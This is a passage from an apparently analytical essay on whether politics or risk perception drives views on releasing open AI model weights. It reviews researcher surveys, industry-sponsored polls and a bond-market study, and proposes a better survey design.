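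Libertarians are usually conservative on economic issues and liberal on social ones, so the two effects work against each other. Someone one standard deviation from the average in those directions on both scales would be expected to see very slightly more risk than average (0.11 minus 0.07) and about the same benefit. This is an inference from the averages, and probably few scientists held both positions this strongly, because the scales were correlated. Still, it doesn't support the idea that libertarian researchers see less risk.

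Bao also grouped the scientists by how much risk and benefit they saw, and compared the groups' opinions on policy. The most supportive group averaged 2.70 on a five-point scale of agreement that advancing AI quickly is more important than protecting society from unknown risks, and the most sceptical group averaged 1.83. The sceptics were also less satisfied with existing rules. But they were more liberal too, so this comparison cannot show how far their politics, rather than their perception of risk, explains these opinions.

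These results are also hard to apply to open weights. The harms on Bao's list were inequality, lost jobs, threats to personal liberty and giving some people too much power, but not hacking or biological weapons. Scientists thought the most likely harm was some people gaining too much power, and preventing that is the main reason Lambert and many others give for publishing weights. A researcher could therefore score high on perceived risk and strongly support open models because of that risk. Any survey that combines all risks into one number will mix such researchers with people who want weights kept private.

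Readers of Astral Codex Ten and of LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, seem likely to include libertarians who worry about AI. Surveys in both communities have asked about the dangers of AI and about politics, with libertarian as an option. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, publishes anonymised answers from consenting readers, so anyone can compare its libertarian readers with the others.

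Such a comparison would be biased. Libertarians who think AI risk is nonsense have less reason to keep reading, so those who remain will be more worried than libertarians elsewhere. The comparison would be more informative if it found the libertarians less worried, because the bias pushes towards the opposite result. It still wouldn't show what they want done about model weights.

Politics does not seem to strongly shape the American public's opinions of AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was not a polarised issue, though supporters of the two parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, based on a national panel from 2023 to 2025, similarly finds attitudes to AI scientists less politicised than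 attitudes to climate scientists. Both studies compare left and right, so they are poorly suited to identifying libertarians, but they make it less likely that the dispute over open weights is ordinary party politics.

### Polls about open models

Polls that ask directly about open models have often come from organisations with an interest in the answer. OpenUK, which represents the open-technology industry, announced poll results on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit. It said that 75% of business professionals wanted large language models to be open and 83% thought open models important for transparency and security (Angert, *Research*, 2023). In a 2024 study by a16z, which invests in companies that build on open-source models, 46% of leaders at Fortune 500 companies strongly preferred such models (cited in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, 2025).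 Meta commissioned a survey of businesses for a report on open-source AI while it was promoting Llama, according to Drummond on the website of the British research company Public First.

A sponsor can get a helpful result without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions and deciding whether to publish. Even if these figures are accurate, they mostly concern what companies would like to buy. A bank may prefer an open model because it is cheap and keeps customers' data in-house, and still want the developer to test it for hacking ability before release. A bank might want that testing more than most companies do.

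Developers' choices about their own models are in some ways better evidence of their views than their survey answers. In McDuff and colleagues' count, a minority chose licences that forbid harmful uses, and these developers evidently cared enough about misuse to depart from standard open-source terms. The count leaves out developers who were so worried that they released nothing.

At least one poll has asked experts whether to ban future open-source models "that can be used to create weapons of mass destruction". *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) reports that they were split. The contrast with the majority in the University College London survey suggests that support for openness weakens when the question names a specific danger. The samples differed, though, and the wording is ambiguous. Even a chemistry textbook can be used to help create a weapon, so some of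 those who opposed a ban may have been thinking of models that add little to what is already in a library, the problem that the idea of marginal risk is meant to address.

### What the bond market might believe

Unlike most survey respondents, investors have money at stake in their views of AI. Björkegren tracked interest rates on long-term American government bonds around the release of 47 models, 23 open and 24 closed, between late 2022 and August 2025. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points for the typical closed model and rose by about the same amount for the typical open one.

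Some economists think interest rates can reveal what people expect from AI. People who expect to be either extremely rich or dead in twenty years have less reason to save now. If many people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract their money. On this theory, open releases made investors think these extreme futures were more likely, and closed releases had the opposite effect.

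The theory predicts the same rise in rates whether investors expect a catastrophe or an extremely good outcome. Investors who feared Llama and investors who welcomed it would both push rates up. The result therefore cannot show that markets regard open models as dangerous, even if it is otherwise correct.

Björkegren also suggests more ordinary explanations. Open models may lead companies to borrow more to build their own systems, or investors may expect the gains to go to different people. Release dates may also have coincided with other economic news. He acknowledges that the sample is small, and in some of his tests the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the existing trend. The difference between open and closed releases was more robust. It did not seem to depend on how good the model was, and among open releases it made little difference whether the developer was Chinese.

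The borrowing explanation would count against Ball's claim that open weights deter investment. But Björkegren also saw signs that shares in American technology companies closely associated with AI did worse around open releases, roughly as Ball would predict, though the pattern was too noisy to rely on. The paper is better evidence that investors distinguish between open and closed models than of how they interpret the difference.

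### A survey that could separate risk from ideology

The main surveys of founders and researchers each cover part of the question.

| Survey | Responses and response rate | Politics | Danger | Releasing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broockman and colleagues | 691 (16%) | In detail | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 524 (17%) | None reported | Priority given to safety | As a research norm |
| Bao | 2,352 (8%) | Liberal to conservative | Social harms | No |
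| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 (7.6% started) | None reported | Greatest worry, risks against benefits | "Open-source", undefined |
| Field | 111 (about 10%) | No | In detail | No |

Combining the columns can't fill the gaps, because different people answered each survey. A fifth of founders in 2017 liked the minimal state and most researchers in 2024 liked open source, but these results don't show whether the same individuals liked both, or how much danger they saw. All five surveys also predate Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

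A better survey would have separate questions on ideology, commercial interest, danger and policy. The ideology questions should cover encryption, copyright, taxes and business regulation, since the three traditions disagree about some of these and a single scale would hide those differences. The questions on commercial interest should cover what a person's employer sells and whether the person owns shares in that company. The questions on danger should ask how likely a particular release is to cause a stated amount of harm that would not otherwise have happened. The policy questions should offer specific options, such as free publication, publication after a test, access for approved researchers, or no release.

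The important comparison is between people who share the same politics but differ in how much harm they expect. If 70% of libertarians who expect serious harm want mandatory tests, compared with only 20% of those who don't, estimates of risk probably explain most of their views on testing. If the figures are 25% and 20%, ideology is the better explanation.

If a fifth of respondents are libertarians, a survey would need about 1,200 responses to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between libertarians and everyone else. At a response rate of 10%, the researchers would have to invite 12,000 people. About 240 of the respondents would be libertarians. If the researchers split them into two equal groups by how much harm they expect, they could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more between the groups. It would be sensible to recruit extra libertarians, as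 Broockman and colleagues did with very large campaign donors.

People may also adjust their estimate of a danger to fit the policy they already prefer. An experiment within the survey would help detect this. Each respondent would read about an imaginary model, with four details varied at random: whether it can build a working attack on a browser, whether an equally capable model is already public, whether its developer is American or Chinese, and whether its release would help or hurt the respondent's employer. Because the details are assigned at random, differences in the answers must come from them. The results would show how much respondents' support for testing, whatever they call themselves, depends on the model's danger and how much it depends on who profits from the release.

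People can answer questions about an imaginary model without facing any consequences, so the researchers should return to the same people after real events. They could ask in advance which test result would change a respondent's mind, and then see whether it did. Researchers who recruited a panel in June 2026 would have had two good opportunities to do this within four months, when testers published results on the hacking ability of Kimi K3 and then GLM-5.3.
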